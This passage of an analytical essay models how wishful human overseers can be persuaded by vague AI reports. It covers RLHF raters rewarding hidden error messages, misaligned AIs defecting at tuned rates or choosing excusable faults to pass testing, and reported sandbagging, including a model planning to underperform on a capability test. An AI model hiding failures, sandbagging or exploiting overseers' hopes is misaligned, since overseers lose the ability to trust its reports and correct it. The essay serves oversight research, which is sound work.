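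Augias and Barreto find a similar split among voters. A politician who wants a proposal to pass aims the evidence at the median voter. When voters' preferences are spread evenly around the median voter's, the message that wins the vote also divides voters' beliefs as much as possible. An AI that needs a majority of a review panel would likewise have to convince only the median member, and disagreement among the others would be weak evidence of the report's quality.

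Persuasion leaves A with an average real loss of about 1.3 per delivery, whereas A would lose nothing by rejecting everything unread. In contrast, Pan and colleagues prove that the biased person in their model, who updates too little, does at least as well with evidence as without it, however the sender designs that evidence. A Bayesian B gains an average of 2.1 per delivery with or without the AI's reports, but a wishful B gains about 2.3, because the AI has to send more informative reports to get anything approved.

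These figures depend on ρ, which nobody has measured for people who oversee AI. At a ρ of 0.25, A's threshold is about 0.65 and A approves 23% of the unsafe work, which is worse than the 14% a Bayesian would approve but far below 77.5%. At a ρ of 1.2, the threshold is below 0.30 and A approves everything without needing a report.

### Penalties, rewards and bonuses

A hospital that worried about A might increase the penalty for approving unsafe software. The table shows the effect of this and two other changes when 30% of the work is safe and the wishful overseers have a ρ of 1.

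| Overseer | Threshold if Bayesian | Threshold if wishful | Unsafe work approved if Bayesian | Unsafe work approved if wishful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.36 | 14% | 77.5% |
| A, losing 9 instead of 3 for approving unsafe work | 0.90 | 0.37 | 5% | 74% |
| A, also gaining 1 for rejecting unsafe work | 0.80 | 0.61 | 11% | 28% |
| A, also gaining 1 for any approval | 0.50 | 0.12 | 43% | 100% |
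| B | 0.75 | 0.92 | 14% | 4% |

Tripling the penalty works well on a Bayesian but barely affects a wishful thinker. No penalty could raise the wishful A's threshold above 1/e (about 0.37), because A responds to a worse possible outcome by believing more firmly that it won't happen. A reward of 1 for catching unsafe work helps much more, because it gives A something to look forward to if the software is faulty.

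In the fourth row, A's verdict payoff of 1 triples the amount of unsafe work a Bayesian lets through. It also lowers the wishful A's threshold to well under the 30% starting probability, so the AI no longer needs to provide any evidence.

Raising the stakes can also do harm. If the hospital doubled both A's reward for approving safe work and the penalty for approving unsafe work, a Bayesian's threshold for approval would stay at 75%. A wishful thinker's threshold would fall to about 14%, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling ρ.

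### Why vague evidence is enough for A

The strength of a clean report as evidence depends on how much more often it accompanies safe work than unsafe work. Clean reports must be seven times as common for safe work as for unsafe work to bring a Bayesian from 30% to 75%. They must be about 26 times as common to bring the wishful B to 92%, but 1.3 times is enough for the wishful A.

A test suite that covers only the easiest doses might reach 1.3, since software that gets those wrong is a little more likely to be unsafe. A sentence such as "We found no serious problems in the cases we examined" might also reach it, if an AI with a faulty product wrote it only slightly less often than an AI with a sound one. Neither involves a false statement or a forged result. The AI can be almost as vague about good work as about bad work and still persuade an overseer who wants to believe the system is safe.

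Augias and Barreto state this in terms of Blackwell informativeness, under which one source of evidence is less informative than another if adding noise to the second can reproduce the first. When there are only two states and wishful thinking favours the action the sender wants, the sender's best evidence is never more informative than the best evidence for a Bayesian receiver. They add that if more informative evidence takes more resources to produce, persuading the wishful receiver also takes fewer resources. Ambiguity is therefore an easy strategy against A, but it would lead to rejection by B.

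With more than two states, the two kinds of evidence may be impossible to rank in this way, but the sender still does at least as well with the wishful receiver if the conditions on payoffs hold for every pair of states. Real software has many possible faults, so "safe" and "unsafe" are a simplification that makes the arithmetic possible. In the discussion of *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong forum post that applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to persuasive AI, one participant expects that defining all possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

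### Whether an AI can commit to a way of reporting

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't hide or alter a result after seeing it. Without that restriction, an AI that found a fault would always prefer to send a clean report. All work would then come with a clean report, so the reports would carry no information and a Bayesian overseer would reject all the work. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender who can commit in this way gains at least as much as it could through any other form of communication, so the percentages above are the most an AI could achieve through its reports.

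They also list institutions that come close to commitment. American law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools adopt grading rules before seeing their students' work, and medical researchers must register a trial's design before enrolling anyone. The hospital could similarly have the AI register a test plan and send the results straight to the overseer, which would stop the AI from suppressing them. But if the AI writes the test plan, it has the same power as the prosecutor, whose advantage comes entirely from choosing the tests.

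Training might substitute for commitment even without such rules. An AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually stay the same across thousands of deliveries, so its reports follow one general policy. Suppose training rewards approval, and overseers grow suspicious of clean reports if too many turn out to be wrong. Always sending clean reports would then earn less reward than admitting some faults, and training could settle on something close to the prosecutor's solution without the AI making a promise. This argument is weaker if overseers adjust slowly, or if the AI can recognise cases in which a false report would go unnoticed.

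*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models such partial commitment. In its main example, a central bank publishes its official report with some fixed probability, and otherwise publishes whatever the country's leader wants. The firm that reads the report can't tell which has happened.

Suppose an AI follows its trained reporting policy some of the time and otherwise writes whatever would win approval. A Bayesian overseer with a threshold of 0.75 will ignore its clean reports unless it follows the policy at least 86% of the time. The wishful B requires 96%. An AI that follows its policy only about 23% of the time can still persuade the wishful A. Assuming that the AI is committed to its policy is therefore demanding for the overseers who are already hard to fool, but fairly mild for A.

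### What the AI and the overseer know about each other

Augias and Barreto assume that the sender knows how wishful the receiver is, and *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) makes the same kind of assumption about a much wider range of biases. The assumption matters because a sender who misjudges the receiver can fail to persuade them at all. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a loss-averse judge and finds that persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates this aversion. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a sender mistakes a biased person for a Bayesian and designs evidence that would raise a Bayesian's belief from 10% to exactly the 50% needed. The biased person's belief stays closer to 10%, so the evidence does not persuade them.

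If the AI wrongly takes a wishful overseer A for a Bayesian, it sends better evidence than it needs to, and A approves 40 deliveries in 100 when vaguer reports would have won about 84 approvals. If it wrongly takes a Bayesian A for a wishful thinker, it gets nothing approved. An AI that is unsure which A it faces can expect more approvals from vague reports if it thinks A is at least 47% likely to be wishful. Training on the verdicts of wishful overseers could also produce vague reports without the AI estimating anything, because such training rewards whatever wins approval.

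Kamenica's (2019) review of the field describes the standard receiver as someone who understands how the information is generated, so the receiver is assumed to know the sender's policy. The hospital's overseer probably doesn't know how often the AI sends clean reports for unsafe software, but could estimate this from past deliveries. Forecasters call predictions calibrated if, for instance, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and an overseer could check the AI's reports in the same way. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) proves that a problem of designing persuasive predictions is equivalent to persuading a receiver whose belief differs from the Bayesian one by an amount that depends on the message. Results about calibration can therefore be relevant to persuasion.

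A track record would help a Bayesian overseer more than a wishful one. About 64% of the deliveries that the wishful A approves are unsafe, and a complete record would show this. But in the model, A already knows it. A starts with the correct Bayesian probability of 36% that a delivery with a clean report is safe, and wishful thinking then distorts that probability.

People may also know that they are prone to wishful thinking. According to Leahy's slides, someone who anticipates this bias prefers uncertainty to end later rather than sooner, because they can hold hopeful beliefs only while it lasts. An overseer like this would have a reason to postpone a decisive test, even if the test required no resources.

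### Experiments on wishful thinking

The extra 3 that separates B from A depends only on whether the work is unsafe, not on the verdict. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested whether payoffs of this kind affect what people believe they see.

In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. On each trial, one direction carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds. The shock depended on the real pattern, not on the answer, so participants could gain only by answering accurately. Researchers varied which direction carried the risk of shock, to rule out a simple preference for left or right.

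Participants were right 72.3% of the time when the pattern was harmless and 68.6% of the time when it could lead to a shock. The gap was about 8 percentage points for the hardest patterns. In three online experiments with 1,054 people, the threat was losing money instead of a shock, and the gaps were about 17, 4 and 8 points. In one of these, participants had up to 40 seconds to judge whether an array of 100 dots contained more red or blue.

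In all four experiments the gap grew as the patterns became harder to identify, which supports the idea that vague evidence makes wishful thinking easier. When the laboratory participants reported their confidence, they put the chance that they had seen a shock pattern at 48.6% on average. The true rate was 50%, and a Bayesian's beliefs would have averaged the same. The difference is small but statistically significant.

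The results fit less well with the idea that people weigh the comfort of a belief against the consequences of being wrong. Engelmann and colleagues expected larger losses to cause more wishful thinking, but raising the loss from £0.10 to £5 had no significant effect, although it made people more anxious. This counts against the prediction that doubling A's payoffs would greatly lower A's threshold. Bonuses for accuracy, up to 200 times larger in some trials than in others, did not reduce wishful thinking in the first three experiments. They reduced it only in the dot-counting task, where people could improve their accuracy by looking longer, and only among those who did. Paying an overseer to be accurate may therefore help only if they can get better evidence.

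Wishfulness varied between people, and some showed the opposite tendency. People's scores in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their scores in the other half, so wishfulness is partly a stable trait. An AI that tracked an overseer's past verdicts might be able to estimate how wishful that overseer is.

Other experiments have produced mixed results. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, asked people to predict an asset's future price from a chart. Everyone could earn a bonus for accuracy and also received a payment, which rose with the price for some and fell with it for others. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices. But Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez found pessimism when they repeated the experiment in 2022, according to Engelmann and colleagues' literature review. The review adds that Coutts (2019), in *Testing models of belief bias*, found wishful thinking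 in only one of three tasks, and that a 2007 meta-analysis found that people's wishes influenced which outcome they predicted but not how probable they said it was.

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had found little wishful thinking because they offered people gains instead of threatening them with losses. Their fifth experiment, with 600 people, described the same kind of payment either as a gain or as a loss. Participants again showed wishful thinking when facing losses, but were somewhat pessimistic when offered gains.

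Augias and Barreto's model can't explain this. Adding the same amount to all of A's payoffs leaves the threshold unchanged, so it should make no difference whether A hopes to win a bonus or fears losing one. Judging dots and stripes is very different from reading a safety report, and the participants' mistakes harmed nobody else. If the pattern does hold in the hospital, an overseer who has already promised the board a launch date would be more prone to wishful thinking than one who could earn a bonus for launching on time.

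## Learning from feedback when the rater sees only part of the work

Many developers train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' work. If the raters see only part of that work, training rewards whatever looks good to them, which can depend on what they hope for.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). An overseer, whom papers on training often call a rater, compares two examples of the AI's work and picks the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a program that scores work, to many such choices, then train the AI to get high scores. In the usual theory, every course of events has a return *G*, its total value to the rater, who picks the first of two with probability

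1 / (1 + exp(−β(*G*₁ − *G*₂)))

The number β measures how consistent the rater is. At zero they choose between the options with equal probability, and at high values they almost always pick the better one. Each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, so the choices of a rater who sees everything will eventually reveal all the returns, up to a constant added to each. This constant doesn't change which behaviour is best.

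### Training on how good the work looks

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a rater who sees only a log of what the AI did. The rater's beliefs form a matrix *B*, with a row for each log the rater might see and a column for each sequence of events that might have happened. Each entry is the probability the rater assigns to that sequence after seeing that log. The rater estimates a log's return by averaging the return *G* of the possible sequences, weighted by the probabilities in the log's row, and uses these estimates to choose between logs.

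Developers who use standard RLHF treat the rater's estimates of return as true returns. Training then favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater on average, even if another policy has a higher average true return.

The one exception is a rater who knows the AI's policy exactly and updates by Bayes' rule. This rater's average estimate would equal the average true return, so the AI would gain nothing by hiding things. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example does gain with a judge like this, but only because the judge must either convict or acquit. Lang and colleagues consider such a well-informed rater unrealistic.

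The paper defines two ways in which training can go wrong, using two kinds of error. The overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true return, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. Each is zero when the rater errs in the other direction. Compared with some reference policy,

- a policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater;
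- a policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return.

Overjustification means giving up too much to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain the week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest on what to do next, but goes through the work in detail for the whole hour. The adviser ends up better informed, but the student is worse off because there is no time left to discuss the next steps.

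A theorem connects the two definitions. Suppose the same events always produce the same log, and standard RLHF selects a suboptimal policy and would not select a particular optimal one. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to that optimal policy. A policy's apparent return equals its true return plus its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The selected policy has a higher apparent return than the optimal one but a lower true return, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

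### Hidden error messages

In the paper's main example, an AI agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with its error messages suppressed, so that a failure does not appear in the log. The rater dislikes this and would subtract a further *r* for a hidden failure.

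When the log shows only the drivers, the agent either stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −4 − *r*. The rater assigns probability *p*ₕ to a hidden failure, so it estimates the return as 1 − *p*ₕ(5 + *r*). A visible failure gets −4, so hiding the failure gets a higher estimate whenever *p*ₕ is below 5/(5 + *r*).

With *r* = 1 the threshold is about 83%, so a rater who strongly suspects a cover-up can still reward one. The table shows the case where the second installation works half the time and *p*ₕ is 50%.

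| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second installation with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries it with error messages suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the third policy, which shows deceptive inflation. The rater overestimates it by 1.5 on average.

Making the rater more suspicious can also make the agent behave worse. Suppose the second installation works only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after installing the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the resulting log at −4.4. The rater values an open attempt at the installation at −2.5, so the agent learns to try an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true return from 1 to −2.5.

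Lang and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with a simulated rater. As they varied *r* and *p*ₕ, the agent switched between hiding errors and logging honestly exactly where the formula predicts. In a second example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, and the rater is 90% confident that no output means success. The agent learned to skip the installation.

### A rater who hopes the installation worked

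The matrix *B* can contain any probabilities, even very optimistic ones, but it is fixed before anyone assigns values to the outcomes. A rater who would lose their job over a hidden failure therefore interprets a log that shows no failure the same way as a rater who wouldn't mind the failure.

Suppose the AI installs the hospital's dosing software. If the log is silent, the installation is equally likely to be a success, worth 1, or a hidden failure, worth −3. An honest error report is worth −0.5, because someone can fix the problem. This example and the calculations below add wishful thinking to Lang and colleagues' model; their paper does not consider it.

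A Bayesian rater values silence at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1 and prefers the error report. A rater with a wishfulness ρ of 1 weights each probability by exp(return), as in Augias and Barreto's model. This rater becomes 98.2% sure that the installation worked, values silence at about 0.93, and prefers silence to the error report.

The Bayesian rater prefers silence only if the chance of a hidden failure is below 37.5%, while the wishful rater prefers it up to about 97%. An AI that rarely succeeds can therefore get better ratings from the wishful rater by suppressing the error messages for nearly all its failures than by admitting them.

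The Bayesian's caution causes a problem here too, because a silent log also gets −1 when it follows a real success, which is less than an honest failure gets. The AI then has a reason to produce long logs that prove its successes, even if nobody wants to read them. The wishful rater values a silent success almost correctly, but overestimates a hidden failure by 3.93, while the Bayesian overestimates it by only 2.

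### Correcting for what the rater believes

If developers knew what the rater believed, they could interpret the ratings accordingly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the raters thought the hand had grasped the ball could interpret their approval as approval of grasping, and reward grasping instead.

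Lang and colleagues prove that if developers know *B* exactly, the rater's choices determine the returns up to a constant and what the paper calls the ambiguity, meaning changes to the returns that would leave every estimate the same. In the graphics example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The ratings therefore determine only a weighted average of the two returns. A reward model could give a very high score to success with the messages suppressed, and an agent trained on it would still hide its errors.

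Lang and colleagues prove that, without ambiguity, small enough errors in the developers' version of *B* cause only small errors in the inferred returns. In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version given *B* found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained.

People don't form probabilities over every possible sequence of events on a computer, so Lang and Forré use features instead. A rater judges how simple, valid or vulnerable to attack a piece of code is, and the rating is found by multiplying each feature's perceived strength by its value to the rater and adding the results. In one of their examples, a rater sees four pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability, so the feedback is compatible with the rater liking vulnerabilities. If the developers add a fifth piece in which the rater notices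 a vulnerability, they can infer all the rater's values correctly, even though the rater still misses the first one.

In both papers, the ratings are linear in the values that developers want to infer. In the hospital example, suppose a developer has already learned from detailed logs that success is worth 1, and let *y* be the unknown value of a hidden failure. If the developer knows that the Bayesian rater considers success and hidden failure equally likely, they can set the expected value equal to the rating, (1 + *y*)/2 = −1, and correctly find that *y* is −3.

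If the same developer applies this equation to the wishful rater, the left side stays the same but the rating is 0.93, so *y* comes out at 0.86. The correction removes almost none of the rater's mistake, so an AI trained on that value would treat a hidden failure as almost as good as a success and much better than an honest error report.

### Beliefs that depend on the values

The developer's equation fails because the wishful rater's probabilities depend on *y*. Knowing the rater's wishfulness and using the correct equation,

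(*e* + *y* × exp(*y*)) / (*e* + exp(*y*)) = 0.93

would still not settle the matter, because this equation has two solutions, −3 and about 0.84. As a hidden failure gets worse, the rater's estimate of silence first falls, to a minimum of about 0.72, and then rises again as they dismiss the possibility more firmly. If a hidden failure were worth −10, the rater would value silence at almost exactly 1. The worse the outcome, the less the ratings reveal about it.

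This calculation assumes that the rater reports the return they expect. Augias and Barreto's wishful thinker also counts the mental effort of distorting their beliefs. Burgh and Melo (2023), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, put the value of an option to such a person at

(1/ρ) ln E[exp(ρ*u*)]

where *u* is the payoff and E is the average under the undistorted probabilities. By this measure, silence is worth about 0.33 to the wishful rater. They still prefer it to the error report, and would do so until the chance of a hidden failure reached 79%. The equation for *y* now has only one solution, but the rating changes by less than 0.02 as *y* goes from −3 to −10. A developer would need an enormous number of comparisons to detect that difference in a rater whose choices are at all noisy.

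An unbiased person who enjoys risk would use the same formula. Burgh and Melo make this connection for wishful thinkers in general, and it creates a problem for anyone who learns values from choices. One rater might understand that silence means even odds and like the gamble, while another wants reliable software but has convinced themselves that it works. Both would make the same choices, but an AI should take risks on behalf of only the first. Standard RLHF collects only choices, but asking the raters how likely it is that the installation worked would distinguish them, since the gambler would answer 50% and the wishful thinker 98%.

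A different measure of mental effort in Burgh and Melo's paper gives a simpler formula. If wishfulness isn't too high, the person values an option at its average payoff plus ρ/4 times its variance. An AI could then improve its ratings by making the hidden outcomes more variable, even if they were no better on average.

At higher levels of wishfulness, that measure also allows what Burgh and Melo call cognitive censoring, where a person gives an unpleasant possibility zero probability. In the hospital example, this happens at a ρ of 1. The rater is then certain that silence means success, and would give the same rating even if a hidden failure were worth −30. Lang and Forré's method relies on the rater sometimes believing that each kind of fault is present. If wishful thinking makes the rater rule out a fault in every log they see, their feedback carries no information about how bad that fault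 is.

### When "passed" looks like a value

A stake in the verdict can also corrupt feedback from a rater whose beliefs are accurate. Suppose the hospital's rater is Bayesian but earns a verdict payoff *b* whenever the log they prefer can be filed as "passed". Silent logs and detailed logs of a success count as passes, but error reports don't. The rater's choices then reflect a value of 1 + *b* for a proven success, −1 + *b* for silence, and −0.5 for an honest error report.

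Standard RLHF teaches the AI to prefer silence once *b* exceeds 0.5. A developer who corrects for the rater's beliefs calculates that a success is worth 1 + *b* and a hidden failure *b* − 3, so the AI learns to hide failures only if *b* exceeds 2.5. The correction therefore protects against small bonuses. It fails with larger ones because it counts the rater's bonus as part of the software's value, so the AI pursues "passed" logs for the hospital even though the hospital gains nothing from them.

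The rater's payoff distorts what the AI learns only when it depends on which option the rater picks. A flat fee for each comparison would add the same amount to both options and cancel out.

Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this kind of failure because it assumes that raters choose what they believe to be best. A rater might see everything, including the suppressed error messages, and still prefer the silent log because of the bonus. The resulting policy would be worse than an honest one, but it would show neither deceptive inflation nor overjustification, since the rater neither overestimates nor underestimates the AI's work. A developer who monitored only the rater's beliefs would therefore find nothing wrong.

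### Whether a stake is only another error

Someone who prefers the simpler model could reply that it already covers all this, because Lang and colleagues allow *B* to be any set of probabilities, including the wishful rater's 98.2% and 1.8%. A developer who put these into the equation instead of even odds would get 0.982 + 0.018*y* = 0.93 and recover the correct value of −3. Any effect of the stake that *B* can't represent might be treated as noise in the rater's choices. On this view, a developer can correct the error a stake causes without knowing that the stake caused it.

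Noise is the weaker part of this argument. In the standard formula, more noise moves every choice probability towards 50% but never past it. With β = 1, the Bayesian picks silence over the error report 38% of the time, and no amount of noise can raise that to the 81% of the wishful rater, who judges by expected return.

The point about *B* holds as long as the raters' incentives and the software's importance stay the same. A developer can then estimate *B* from cases where the truth later came out, without knowing whether hope or habit produced it. But the estimate has to be very accurate, because a rater's feedback depends only slightly on the value of an outcome the rater considers very unlikely. If the developer put the rater's confidence at 97% instead of 98.2%, the inferred value of a hidden failure would be −1.4 instead of −3.

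The larger difficulty is that a fitted *B* is valid only for the stakes under which it was fitted. Suppose the hospital starts using the software for more dangerous drugs, making success worth 2 and a hidden failure −6. The wishful rater becomes even more confident and values silence at almost 2. The developer, still using the old *B*, would infer that a hidden failure is worth about 1.85, nearly as much as success. If the hospital instead brought in a Bayesian rater, the old *B* would imply that a hidden failure was worth about −110. An AI trained on that figure would take extreme measures to avoid any suspicion of a hidden failure.

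In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, larger losses did not significantly increase wishful thinking, so a fitted *B* might stay more accurate than these figures suggest when the size of the stakes changes. But the errors depended on which answer was linked to the threat, so a *B* fitted to raters who hope for success would mislead a developer about raters who hope to find faults. The AI may also change the stakes, if it can get the rater to promise a launch date.

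Lang and Forré show why a belief model must do more than reproduce the feedback. They construct a trivial model with a single feature, "goodness", and let the rater perceive whatever amount of goodness the ratings imply. This model fits any feedback, but to specify it, the developer must already know the true returns they wanted to learn.

Lang and Forré's practical proposal is more flexible than a fixed matrix. A capable AI model would supply the features, and a version of it that imitates the rater would supply the beliefs. Developers could create the imitation by instructing the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A typical evaluator doesn't have this rater's bonus, and an earlier version of the model might miss the same faults as the rater without reproducing the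 rater's hopes. Developers could describe the bonus in the instructions, but nobody has tested whether the model's internal beliefs would then shift as the rater's do.

A developer could also give raters opposite stakes. If half the raters earned *b* for choosing a log that passes and the other half lost *b*, the payoffs would cancel out and the raters' average valuation of silence would be −1. Wishful thinking wouldn't cancel exactly, because it doesn't change in proportion to the stakes.

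## A developer decides whether to deploy after testing

After training, the developer must decide whether to deploy the AI. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* models this decision as a game. An evaluator tests one copy of the AI, sees whether it complies or defects, and then decides whether to deploy a second copy. A misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with the developer's, wants to be deployed and then defect. As before, the evaluator gains 1 from deploying an AI that complies and loses 1 from deploying one that defects, so they lose only if they misjudge the AI.

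Most developers also gain from the launch itself. Suppose the evaluator receives a verdict payoff *b* for deploying the AI, however it behaves. The paper has no such payoff, so the results for *b* in this section extend its model. If a misaligned AI is certain to defect once deployed, and *p* is the probability that the AI is aligned, deploying it is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) + *b*. The evaluator therefore deploys when *p* is at least

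(1 − *b*)/2

A *b* of 0.6 lowers this threshold from 50% to 20%. When *b* is 1, deploying the AI is never worse than shelving it, so the test result doesn't affect the decision.

### Whether the AI can recognise a test

The paper's main example is a coding assistant that might write code with security holes. The company runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if it sees no defection, and then uses it 10,000 times.

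If a misaligned AI can always recognise a test, it complies during testing and defects afterwards, so the developer learns nothing from the tests about how it will behave in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode.

If the AI can't tell tests from real use, it has to defect at the same rate *d* in both. Suppose it gains 1 from each defection in use and nothing from complying. It then chooses *d* to maximise

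(1 − *d*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × *d* × 10,000

The AI's best rate of defection is 1 in 1,001. At that rate it has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it adds about ten security holes over the 10,000 uses. Testing therefore catches most misaligned AIs and restrains the rest. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls this restraint a disciplining effect. If complying in use is worth even a thousandth as much to the AI as defecting, the paper's formula implies that it should never defect.

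An AI might also see conclusive signs of whether it is being tested or in real use, but only on some inputs. If real inputs often contain such signs, the AI can comply until it sees a sign of real use. It then passes every test, so running more tests doesn't help. If test inputs usually contain signs instead, an input without one is probably real, so the AI defects on it. It will sometimes defect on a test this way, so running more tests can increase the chance of catching it.

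*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) lists possible signs that an AI is being tested, including prompt structure, the available tools and formatting quirks. It argues that wider test coverage can shift misbehaviour, without reducing it, into situations that the AI can distinguish from tests.

### What a clean record is worth

The paper starts with a deliberately naive safety argument, in which a misaligned AI defects at random on 1% of inputs, whether or not it is being tested. Before testing, the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. A misaligned AI would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so passing them all reduces the odds of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000.

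This assumes that the evaluator counts every defection. The paper notes that a real evaluator may attribute harm to something else, but doesn't connect this to the evaluator's interests. An evaluator who wants to deploy the AI could blame a security hole on an ambiguous instruction or a badly written test. Let *q* be the probability that they explain away any one defection. A misaligned AI then gets a clean record with probability

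[1 − 0.01(1 − *q*)]¹⁰⁰⁰

The table shows how likely the AI is to be misaligned after a clean record. These are new calculations, not the paper's. The middle column assumes that the evaluator judges each defection independently. The last column assumes that one excuse covers either all the defections or none of them.

| Chance of explaining away a defection (*q*) | Chance of misalignment, independent excuses | Chance of misalignment, one excuse for all |
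|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 47% |
| 0.99 | 47.5% | 49.7% |

When *q* is 0.9, a misaligned AI with a clean record has typically defected about nine times, and the evaluator has excused every defection. If the company still reported odds of 1 in 20,000, it would understate the risk several thousandfold.

If the evaluator excused each fault independently, the company could make up for a *q* of 0.9 by running ten times as many tests. That wouldn't work if the evaluator had decided that the test environment was misconfigured and dismissed every similar fault for that reason. An evaluator who became more suspicious with each excuse would do better than the middle column shows. But people don't always become more suspicious. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models people who misread new information as support for what they already think,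 and shows that they can become almost certain of something false. An evaluator could have this bias with or without a stake in the result.

A verdict payoff can also lead an evaluator to deploy an AI with a weak record. Suppose the evaluator loses 9 instead of 1 by deploying a misaligned AI. They should then require a 90% chance of alignment, but a *q* of 0.9 leaves that chance at 73%. A verdict payoff of 2 lowers the threshold to 70%, so they deploy the AI even if they know exactly how lenient they have been.

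### Faults that pass for honest mistakes

A strategic AI would exploit this leniency. If it can't recognise tests but knows *q*, its best defection rate is 1/[1,001(1 − *q*)]. At a *q* of 0.9 this is about 1%, ten times the rate for a strict evaluator, so the AI adds about 100 security holes after deployment instead of ten. Its chance of passing stays at 37%, so a developer who tracked how often misaligned AIs failed would see no change as the evaluators became more lenient.

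The AI can also choose faults that are easy to excuse. In the same model, its expected gain from a type of fault is proportional to the value of each fault divided by 1 − *q*. Suppose evaluators never excuse a hidden back door but excuse 99% of missing input checks. Even if a missing check is worth a tenth as much to the AI as a back door, the AI can expect ten times the total gain from missing checks, because it can leave out many more checks than it can insert back doors.

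The paper considers the extreme case, in which an action called "pretend" helps the misaligned AI and looks exactly like compliance. A misaligned AI would then never comply, because pretending is just as safe and benefits it more.

Evaluators often have good reasons to call a fault a mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) finds that AI models' errors become less coherent the longer they spend reasoning and acting. It concludes that advanced AIs doing complex tasks will probably fail inconsistently, without pursuing a stable goal. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied too much on anecdotes and were too quick to attribute human traits to the animals. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that the same wrong answer might be deception by one AI and a mistake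 by another. One lenient judgement is therefore poor evidence that an evaluator is biased.

The number of faults can be more informative than any single fault. Suppose an aligned AI accidentally leaves security holes in 0.5% of tasks, while a misaligned one leaves them in 1.5%, counting both accidents and sabotage. Any one hole could plausibly be an accident. But if the AI was equally likely to be aligned or misaligned before testing, and 1,000 tests produce 15 holes, the odds are nearly 700 to 1 that it is misaligned. An evaluator who excuses each hole as an accident and deletes it from the record loses this evidence.

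### Low scores that suit the tester

Developers also test whether an AI has dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that the results often determine which safety measures apply. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. A low score suits both a developer who wants to avoid expensive precautions and an AI that wants to be deployed without them.

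*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* gives an example of how this could happen. Claude 3.7, a model made by Anthropic, read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to get some answers wrong to keep its score below 50%, then decided that the real test might be of its ethics and submitted the correct answers.

*Propensities Please* (2026) tested whether a stronger incentive would produce more sandbagging. Researchers gave a model ordinary data-analysis questions and told it in a note that a high score would count as a sign that it could sabotage research. The model sandbagged on 43% of the questions. The researchers then trained it further on synthetic documents to teach it that the evaluation had real consequences and that high scores would be penalised. After this training, it sandbagged on 96%.

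A high score proves that an AI has a capability, but an AI that has it can still score low. The strength of a low score as evidence depends on the test's sensitivity, the chance that it reveals a capability the AI has. *Calibrating alignment evals* makes a similar point about alignment tests, where a 97% pass rate is much weaker evidence at 60% sensitivity than at 99%. Suppose an AI is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and a safe AI always scores low. After a low score, the chance that the AI is dangerous is 29% if the test has 60% sensitivity and 1% if it has 99%.

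The evaluator can raise the sensitivity, perhaps by giving the AI better tools or training it briefly on the task, but this takes effort. As with the search for faults, an evaluator with a stake has less reason to make that effort, since better testing can only raise the score. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accuses companies of underestimating their models' capabilities by not trying hard enough to bring them out.

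An AI can underperform on tests without intending to. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, developers might accidentally train an AI to underperform, for example when an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge only hides it. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses a sequence of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence, but a developer who is happy with the low scores has little reason to run it.

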